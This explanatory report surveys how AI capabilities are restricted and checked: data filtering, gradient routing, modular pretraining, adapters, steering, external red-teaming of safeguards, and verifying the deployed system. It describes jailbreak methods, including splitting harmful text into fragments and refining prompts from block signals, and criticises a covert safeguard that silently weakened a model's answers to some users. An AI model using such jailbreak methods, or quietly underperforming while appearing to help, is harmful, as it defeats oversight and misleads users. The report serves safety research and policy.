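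Filters can also remove pieces of text smaller than a document. An article about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* in a single sentence, and dropping the whole article wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

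An operator cannot switch the missing knowledge back on in a filtered model, so if it wants some users to have a model that learned virology in training, it has to train a second one.

### Confining a subject to reserved weights

During training, software calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the subject of the text, so that the model learns different subjects in different parts of its network.

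Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a reserved region, then deleted the region. The deletion at first damaged the model badly, raising its error by 1.94 on ordinary educational text and 1.69 on hazardous biology. After a short repair and brief retraining on two biology documents, the increases were 0.03 on educational text and 0.18 on hazardous biology. So the method removed some biology knowledge, but an operator can't switch off a part for a single request if the model needs repairs afterwards.

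Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called selective gradient masking. For each weight, the update is

New weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

where the mask is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The treatment depends on the text's label:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
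| Labelled as the restricted subject | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Labelled as harmless | Set to zero, not updated | Used and updated |
| Unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |

The developer sets the reserved weights to zero while training on harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer removes the subject by setting those weights to zero permanently.

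The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved 1.6–3.1% of the components in each layer for biology. They compared it with filtered models by asking how much less computing an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A high figure is therefore good for biology and bad for everything else:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
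|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, biology removed | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and the related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because the computing saved by filtering was used to train them on other articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, and its damage to related subjects fell between theirs. An attacker needed 350 steps of retraining to restore the biology after selective masking or the stricter filter, but only 50 after RMU.

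### What happens to mislabelled text

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Selective masking can limit the damage. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject from labelled text, they also help to predict unlabelled text on that subject, so most of what the model learns from the unlabelled text goes into those weights too. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption.

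Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving some weights for Spanish so that it could later be removed. To measure how much Spanish would leak into the other weights, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved weights removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which means less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though that is a very small range from which to predict how a leading model would behave.

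The model never learned biology well under the settings that removed it best, which is a problem for anyone who wants a switch rather than a permanent removal. Even with the reserved weights in place, it did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Loosening the settings reduced this penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after removal from 99% to 88%. Looser settings would thus give vetted biologists a better model but leave a little more biology in everyone else's.

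### The larger tests of 2026

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model to be switched from the start. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. A layer's output is

Output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a restricted subject always trains its own module, and in the main tests it also trained the core half the time. During a fifth of the training on ordinary text, the software switched on a random module so that the core would work equally well with or without it.

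They first tried GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. The scores below show how much of an ordinary model's training computing would give the same result, so 1 means equally good:

| Method | Other topics | Topic switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
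| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored very close to separately trained models with a fifth of their training compute. The scores for missing topics look high because children's stories use mostly the same language, whatever the topic. Retraining almost completely reversed unlearning.

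The researchers then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between subjects switched on and off widened as the models grew. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the data for a model with 400 million weights, the score on the restricted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

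These results are encouraging, but they measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out an attack. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. The retraining attack used about 0.5 million tokens, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would remain after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

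### Adapters and steering vectors

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one:

New matrix = W + B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has only about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A server can therefore store many adapters and choose one for each request.

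An adapter can supply a capability or suppress one. Roland and colleagues trained a core model without the restricted subjects, then trained an adapter for each subject. If the server fails to attach an adapter, the user loses that capability. In *Locket* (2025), the model has every capability, and the server attaches adapters that make it refuse to use those the user isn't allowed. If the server fails to attach one of these, the user gains access to a restricted capability. Supplying capabilities is therefore safer, but suppressing them is easier to do with an existing model.

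*Locket* trains one adapter for each locked feature, so ten features need ten adapters rather than one for each of the 1,023 possible combinations. But in Roland and colleagues' tests, performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active, while GRAM's modules worked well together. This difference matters for a vetted laboratory that needs help with both virology and nuclear physics.

A steering vector changes the model's activations instead of its weights. To make one, a developer can average the activations on text about a subject and subtract the average on other text. While the model answers, the server adds a multiple of the result:

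New activations = activations + a × steering vector

A positive value of a pushes the model towards the subject, and a negative value pushes it away. Training can make this kind of steering simpler. Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its activations. Increasing that number made the model write about California. Related words such as "Sacramento" also became linked to the number, even though they had not been labelled.

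*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers activations to enforce several levels of permission without fine-tuning, because separate adapters become harder to maintain as the number of user roles grows. But like the activation methods in the previous section, steering leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a jailbreak might still reach it. Steering is better suited to discouraging a behaviour than to guaranteeing that a capability is absent.

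### Serving vetted and ordinary users

With modules or adapters, the operator would switch on only what the user's access tier allows. An ordinary user's request would go through the core alone, while a vetted virologist's would also use the virology module. A user couldn't turn that module on by rewording a request, because the server would set the switch before the model processes the prompt. Fable, by contrast, has the same weights as Mythos, so a successful jailbreak can expose the dangerous capability.

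This protection disappears if the switch is part of the prompt. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret key in the user's message determines which adapter the model uses. Anyone who obtains the key gets access, and the method does not control what the chosen adapter has learned.

The main saving is in training and serving. Covering every combination of four restricted subjects would take 16 filtered models but only one model with four modules. In Roland and colleagues' model with 800 million weights, each module had about 49 million. The servers would hold about 25% more weights for all four modules, but a request that used one module would need only about 6% more. Ordinary and vetted users could share servers, so a rarely used version would not need its own machines. The operator would still have to test the combinations it offered, because a model that is safe with each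 module separately may not be safe with two together.

Sharing servers also weakens security, since a thief who copied all the weights would get the modules too. The operator could keep the modules on separate, better-protected servers, but would lose some of the saving. For an open-weight release, the developer could publish only the core. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing both public and private capabilities in one model, with a secret key that rearranges the weights to unlock the private ones. Such a key is easier to distribute than a large adapter, but the developer can't take it back once it leaks.

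None of these experiments shows removable modules or capability adapters working in a frontier product. Developers do use simpler methods. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic data filtering, although O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic also used steering on Fable 5, at first without telling users.

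### Choosing the subject in advance

Methods that act during training all require the developer to know which capability will matter and to recognise the text that teaches it. Virology is a good candidate because the danger is well known and much of the knowledge comes from specialised papers. Even in virology, though, the text is difficult to label. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

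Cybersecurity is harder to switch off, as it is to unlearn, because finding flaws depends on general skill with code. Roland and colleagues trained the cybersecurity module on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, but used most ordinary code to train the core. Switching the module off would therefore probably leave much of that skill in place.

Some capabilities, such as Fable 5's skill at predicting how virus shells assemble, also appear without any obvious source. A developer that did not expect the skill could not have labelled the relevant text before training. A broad biology module might have contained some of the skill, but switching it off would also have removed much harmless biology.

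Filtering can also make it harder to restrict a model by subfield later. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could recognise medical text well enough to learn to refuse medical questions, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If the developer later wanted to allow questions about one and block questions about the other, the model itself would be poor at separating them.

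*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to spare developers from planning ahead by moving hazardous knowledge after the model has been trained. It uses Intern-S2, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. Further training moves the hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can then remove. But removing them still left 30.5–36.6 points of the WMDP biology score in the rest of the model, so a separate cleanup was needed. The cleanup alone suppressed answers to the test but left knowledge of neighbouring subjects in place. Removing the experts also took out some of that knowledge, which makes the removal more thorough but loses more legitimate biology.

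## How can outsiders check what a restriction does?

An operator that announces a restriction is usually claiming three things: that it stops the dangerous use, that it stops little else, and that the system now running is the one people tested. Most of the published figures come from the operators themselves. Checking each claim takes different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can gather it |
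|---|---|---|
| The restriction stops the dangerous use | Attacks by skilled people, with a record of how long they took | Hired testers, government institutes, bug-bounty participants |
| It stops little else | Legitimate requests, with a count of those blocked or answered worse | The operator, from real traffic; outsiders, for subjects they choose to test |
| The running system is the tested one | Proof of which weights, prompts, classifiers and settings are in use | Almost nobody outside the operator |

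Each claim about a restriction needs its own evidence. A classifier that blocked every request would stop all dangerous use, but it would also block all legitimate use. Even a perfect test score for one classifier is no evidence about the classifier that replaces it.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a tester sends 3,000 harmful requests, each chosen independently, and the safeguards stop them all. If the safeguards really fail at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

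(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If a restriction holds in about 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. But at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed ten times on average, and would almost certainly succeed at least once. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

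Attackers also study what the safeguards block and change their approach, while the calculation assumes they pick requests at random from the same pool as the tester. An attacker who gets through once can reuse the wording or publish it, so the failure rate can quickly jump from 0.1% to nearly 100%. And a test made up of 3,000 rewordings of one jailbreak covers little more than that jailbreak.

Testers therefore also report how much time and skill a successful attack takes. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic said it expected the model's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

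### Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 said that over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had found no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, roughly that many hours went into a public competition to attack an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

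If the 2,000 submissions had been independent, the results would imply a failure rate below about 0.15%. But the participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers can do both. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 also differed from Fable's, because one component, a probe, has to be trained separately for each model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack with tools, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its methods needed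 a lot of adaptation, so the time it took does not measure how strong the safeguards are.

These few days revealed more about the weaknesses than the 2,000 submissions did, though the institute also counted partial successes and the bounty did not. Private firms had mixed results, mostly against Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards.
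- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.
- A partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable's own safeguards, and none worked. This is reassuring about casual attackers but not about anyone who can invent a new method.

Anthropic reported that the US government's testers at CAISI had found both the launch safeguards and the new classifier extremely strong, but it did not give the number of attempts, the hours spent or the success rate. Outsiders therefore can't compare CAISI's result with the British one, or tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

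CAISI and the UK institute have found serious faults in safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks they found in earlier safeguards, including one that split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. If these testers have enough time and find no faults, that is therefore stronger evidence than the same result from testers who have never found any.

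### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also published a draft scale for rating them, so that a company and a government would not again disagree about whether a finding was trivial or alarming. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

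- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different attacks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to use?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, regardless of the other answers. Amazon's finding would probably be level 0, because every weaker model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Reviewers may raise a level that seems too low, but they may not lower one.

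The scale would make it easier to see where officials and Anthropic disagree, since officials could accept most of its scores and dispute one. Independent tests would still be needed to establish what other tools can do. The company whose product was offline ran those comparisons in June, so they weren't independent.

### Measuring the legitimate use that is lost

Measuring collateral loss across the whole service requires real requests, which only the operator has, but outsiders can measure it for particular subjects. Anthropic has published a list of cybersecurity tasks that Fable should allow, so anyone can write several hundred requests for one of them, such as log analysis, and count how many are blocked.

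Independent testers learned something about Fable 5's restrictions by accident when they tried to measure its ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, while Vals AI saw it refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's figure was under 5% of sessions. These results are consistent because a benchmark contains far more difficult science than ordinary traffic does. But a biologist would have learned more from Vals AI's figure than from Anthropic's average.

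The safeguards also made testing harder. Claude Code recorded each switch to the older model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's rule of keeping all prompts for 30 days would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so the published scores may soon be out of date.

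### The hidden restriction on AI development

All of these checks depend on being able to see when a restriction has acted. Fable 5 originally gave no sign when safeguards limited its help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in the system card, published on 9 June 2026. According to the original passage, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the safeguards would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, steering its internal activations or applying a small adjustment to its weights, rather than have it fall back to another model.

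Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but thought the most dangerous developers would ignore the rule. It was worried about speeding up companies that might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

The disclosure was easy to miss because the system card was 319 pages long and the launch announcement listed only the visible restrictions, saying that users would be told whenever those applied. Within hours, researchers found the passage and objected to it on social media. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said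 it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

Some of these objections apply to any restriction on AI research, visible or not, but secrecy added another problem. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that a researcher could never know whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer. Suppose a team asks Fable to program a new training method and compare it with the standard one. If the safeguard weakens the code for the new method, the team will conclude that the method doesn't work, and may publish that conclusion. A refusal would have delayed the team without giving them a false result.

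Safety researchers were especially likely to trigger the safeguard, since they often study how large models are trained. Several told the essay's author that they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger it, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. The restriction could therefore discourage far more use than the 0.03% of traffic it affected.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did, and software using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that it did so partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own AI chips.

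Lambert welcomed the change but wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that it did not fully restore trust. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives a reason for continuing concern. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, but a model trained to follow those principles can still mislead users if the company secretly weakens it while it is answering. Forethought therefore wants companies to treat guarantees about the running system as seriously as the published rules for how the model behaves.

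### Can a hidden safeguard be narrower?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

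Hiding a restriction can make it harder to probe. An attacker who sees a block knows at once that the attempt has failed. Boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this signal to improve a prompt over many attempts, keeping the changes that bring it closer to getting through. The operator needs a wide safety margin to stop such a search. If the attacker always gets a plausible answer, they have no clear signal to follow, and a smaller margin may be enough.

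Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

But a determined attacker can detect a hidden safeguard by measuring results. Suppose Fable completes 60% of a company's engineering tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened. The company would have a good chance of noticing the difference if it tried about 400 tasks disguised as ordinary programming and another 400 worded plainly. A rival laboratory can afford to run that many tasks but a doctoral student probably can't, so the student is more likely to be deceived.

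Outsiders also couldn't check the claim of "very few false positives". The 0.03% estimate covered every affected request and didn't separate frontier developers from people caught by mistake. Operators find some of their classifiers' faults through complaints, but users who don't know they have been flagged can't complain. Anthropic could later have widened the restriction without anyone outside noticing.

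A false positive also does more damage when it is hidden, which may be why Anthropic didn't use the method for cybersecurity, where the danger is greater. If Fable silently did a worse job of searching a hospital's software for flaws, the hospital might believe its systems were safe. A narrow hidden restriction can therefore do more total damage than a wider visible one, and only someone with access to the operator's records could tell whether it did.

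### Testing which model is answering

Even when a restriction is visible, outsiders usually can't confirm that the operator is running the version that testers examined, but they can look for statistical evidence. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary, though each answer has a fairly stable frequency. A tester can therefore send the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy known to be genuine, then compare how often each answer appears.

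For example, suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a certain question 50% of the time and a substitute does so 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs this many answers from each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

Combining many prompts reduces the number of answers needed for each. The test works best for open-weight models, because anyone can download a genuine copy for comparison. For a hosted model like Fable, an outsider can only compare today's answers with last month's. The comparison can reveal a change but not its cause, which might be a new classifier, a new system prompt or a server upgrade.

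The test is also poor at finding rare restrictions. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic would alter about three of 10,000 ordinary requests. An operator that wanted to cheat could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

Special hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner is not supposed to be able to change. When it starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. If evaluators have recorded the fingerprint of the version they tested, a customer can check that the two match. This is called attestation. Ansari found that the necessary hardware is already on sale, but that none of the four large providers surveyed let customers check answers from their main AI services this way. Ansari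 expects that offering such checks could take two to three years.

Attesting a fingerprint of Fable's weights would not be enough, since Mythos has the same weights. The fingerprint would also have to cover the classifiers, their thresholds, the system prompt and anything that alters the model's activations. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers several times between June and November, and each change would have required a new fingerprint and new tests.

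With a cryptographic proof, outsiders would not have to rely on the chip's maker. The operator first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint and fixes the weights without revealing them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof lets anyone confirm, without seeing the weights, that the answer came from running them on that input. Researchers have done this for small models, but for a leading model the proofs would take far too much time and computing to be practical. Ansari estimates that the method needs five to ten years of research.

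| Method | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | The answers differ from those of a reference copy | Why they differ; whether rare requests get different treatment |
| Attested hardware | A sealed machine loaded a particular set of files | That nothing outside the machine altered the request or answer; that the chip's maker is trustworthy |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from the committed weights and the stated input | That a classifier also ran, unless the proof covers it; that the committed model is the one evaluators tested |

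These methods can only show that the running system is the one that was tested earlier. Evidence that the restriction works has to come from that test, so even a perfect proof of identity can't make up for a poor test.

### Tools that depend on an honest operator

Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use, from counting tokens to shutting down a deployment. Fifteen have a commercial basis, meaning that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology in a real product. Reports of capability tests count among the fifteen even though no provider in the survey signs them cryptographically, so readers have to trust that the company tested the model it named and left nothing out.

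Ansari then rated how well each method would hold up against different parties. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against ordinary users with few resources, but only three were adequate against users with the resources of a state. When the party running the model was itself a state or had similar resources, no method was adequate and seventeen were rated inadequate. Most of the methods rely on the records and filters of commercial platforms, which such an operator can avoid by running the model on its own computers.

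The three methods that gave partial protection were attested hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and limits on the number of requests. A state might compromise the keys behind the first two. These ratings are Ansari's own judgement, but different ratings would probably not change the poor result, mainly because an outsider can't rely on records that the suspect produces.

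These tools are therefore most useful when a company is broadly willing to be checked. They can catch its mistakes and make unannounced changes harder, but they couldn't verify a treaty between governments that distrusted each other.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

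OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

People with this kind of access could in principle check things that no outside test can reveal. They could compare the deployed classifier with the one that testers attacked, or read a sample of flagged requests to see how many were legitimate. They could also have audited the hidden restriction on AI development, including the estimate of 0.03%, without showing attackers where its limits were. Whether they can do this in practice depends on the scope of each agreement and the privacy rules for customer data.

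The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR's staff can publish a criticism, but they can't order Anthropic to fix a classifier. Six people also can't follow every change at a company that updates its safeguards every few weeks, so they have to choose what to look at. Redactions make the evaluators' conclusions harder for readers to check, because the details that would help an attacker, such as a classifier's exact threshold, are often the ones readers would need.

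## When is it safer to restrict more than the known problem requires?

Building and testing a narrow restriction can take weeks, and a dangerous model may do a lot of harm in that time. An operator often has to act before it knows how far the danger extends or whether a narrow restriction will work. A broad restriction blocks more legitimate use but is less likely to miss part of the danger. Anderljung and Hazell's formula can show whether a restriction is better than none, but to choose between a broad and a narrow one, an operator has to compare the losses each would cause over time.

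### Counting the daily loss

For any restriction,

Daily loss = expected harm that gets through + legitimate benefit lost

Both terms have to be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Suppose a newly discovered jailbreak would do 20 units of harm a day if the operator did nothing. Shutting the model down would stop all of this but cost users 6 a day. A classifier aimed at the jailbreak would take five days to build, then stop 90% of the harm and cost users 0.5 a day, so its daily loss would be 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The table compares four plans over 30 days, for this jailbreak and for a milder one that does 4 units of harm a day:

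| Plan | Total loss, harm of 20 a day | Total loss, harm of 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 600 | 120 |
| Keep running for five days, then apply the fix | 162.5 | 42.5 |
| Shut down for all 30 days | 180 | 180 |
| Shut down for five days, then apply the fix | 92.5 | 52.5 |

The operator should shut down at once for the severe jailbreak and reopen when the classifier is ready. It should keep running for the mild one, because a five-day shutdown would lose 30 in value and prevent only 20 in harm.

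These totals assume that the classifier works. If there is an even chance that it stops nothing, the expected daily loss after installing it for the severe jailbreak is

0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 20.5 = 11.5

The shutdown costs only 6 a day, so the operator should wait until it knows more before bringing the model back online. The two options break even when the chance of failure is about 19%.

Testing a fix can be worthwhile even when the fix is unlikely to fail. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, nobody would notice a failure without a test, and two more days of shutdown would allow a conclusive one. The delay adds 3.4 to the loss. After that, the test reduces the expected loss by 1.45 a day because the operator never relies on a useless fix, so the benefit outweighs the delay in less than three days.

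In general, the broader of two restrictions is better if

Harm × (broad coverage − narrow coverage) > benefit lost to the broad one − benefit lost to the narrow one

where harm means the daily harm with no restriction. The operator rarely knows these numbers well, but the formula shows which facts about an incident matter.

### What favours a broad restriction

Broad restrictions can be safer when nobody yet knows the scope of the danger. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of doing 4 units of harm a day and a 20% chance of opening up a whole class of attacks and doing 100. The expected harm is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2, so a shutdown that does 6 units of harm is justified, even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

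The June order against Fable 5 partly fits this description. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that their severity was still disputed two weeks after the order. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models suggest the danger was small, but officials did not have those results on 12 June. However, Anthropic could probably have run the tests in a few days, so uncertainty about scope justifies a short suspension better than one of almost three weeks.

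Severe or irreversible harm also favours acting broadly. Most users can resume their work when an operator lifts a shutdown, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Even a tiny chance of such harm can justify a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown causes 6 units of harm a day, and the disaster it prevents would cause 5 million. If the daily chance of that disaster is one in 100,000, it adds 50 units to the expected daily harm, and the shutdown is worthwhile. If the true chance is ten times smaller, it adds only 5, and the shutdown is no longer worthwhile on that ground alone. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so the decision depends heavily on how cautious the operator wants to be.

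Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

When harm spreads fast, the operator has to compare the loss from a shutdown with the total harm it expects while building the fix, not with today's harm. If the fix takes five days and harm starts at 1 a day and doubles daily, the total harm is 31, slightly more than the 30 lost by shutting down for all five days at 6 a day. An operator that measured the growth accurately could wait until the fourth day to shut down and lose only 19, but operators seldom have such good data early in an incident.

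Grok's image editing in January 2026 is the clearest case. By the lower of the two estimates, the chatbot's account on X posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. X chose narrower limits than suspending image generation on that account. A temporary suspension would have been safer because people can keep copies of images after X removes them. It would also have disrupted little, since people could still have used Grok to look things up and check facts.

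A narrow fix also stops less harm as attackers adapt. In the example with harm of 20 a day, the classifier is better than a shutdown only while it stops at least 72.5% of the harm. If it starts at 90% and attackers' new techniques reduce that by ten percentage points a day, it falls below 72.5% on the second day. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox exploit to Fable's launch safeguards, so a fix for one technique might hold off a skilled team for less than a week. A block on a whole subject is harder, though not impossible, to get around by rewording a request.

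An operator should be wary of relying on an untested fix. Grok's chatbot still made sexualised images for Reuters reporters after X announced limits. Those limits may have covered only Grok's public account, but such a gap is a common reason narrow fixes fail.

### What favours a narrow one

A shutdown does more harm when many people depend on the model. If that harm were 25 a day in the example instead of 6, a shutdown would be worse than doing nothing. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI rolled it back rather than shutting it down, so hundreds of millions of people kept a working chatbot. That was reasonable because OpenAI had an earlier version ready and the fault was mostly less dangerous than a cyberattack.

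Exempting critical users can make a broad restriction acceptable. If emergency services and energy companies that the operator has already vetted account for 80% of the loss of 25, exempting them reduces the loss to 5. The restriction still blocks nearly all potential attackers. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want operators to approve such customers before an incident.

Restrictions on cybersecurity can also do harm by stopping defenders. When estimating the harm from a shutdown, the operator should include the attacks that defenders would have prevented. If these add 3 a day to an estimate of 6, the total is 9. The security leaders who protested in June were making this kind of argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accepted a similar harm in advance, warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would at first hinder legitimate work more than the company ultimately intended. The company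 planned to start with a small group of testers for advanced cyber work and then open access to more defenders.

A restriction achieves less when attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. If four fifths of the harm in the example would happen anyway through other models, shutting this one down prevents 4 a day rather than 20, and does more harm than good. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that attackers have alternatives. The research group tried to get four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the group broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

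However, a model that is easier to jailbreak may also be less capable, so an operator has to test whether that model can do the same dangerous task. The argument is also convenient for operators, because two companies that sell equally dangerous models can each say that restricting its own would achieve nothing, and both models stay in service. A common minimum standard would address this better than leaving each company to decide alone. FAR.AI proposed one made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses.

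### Grading jailbreaks by severity

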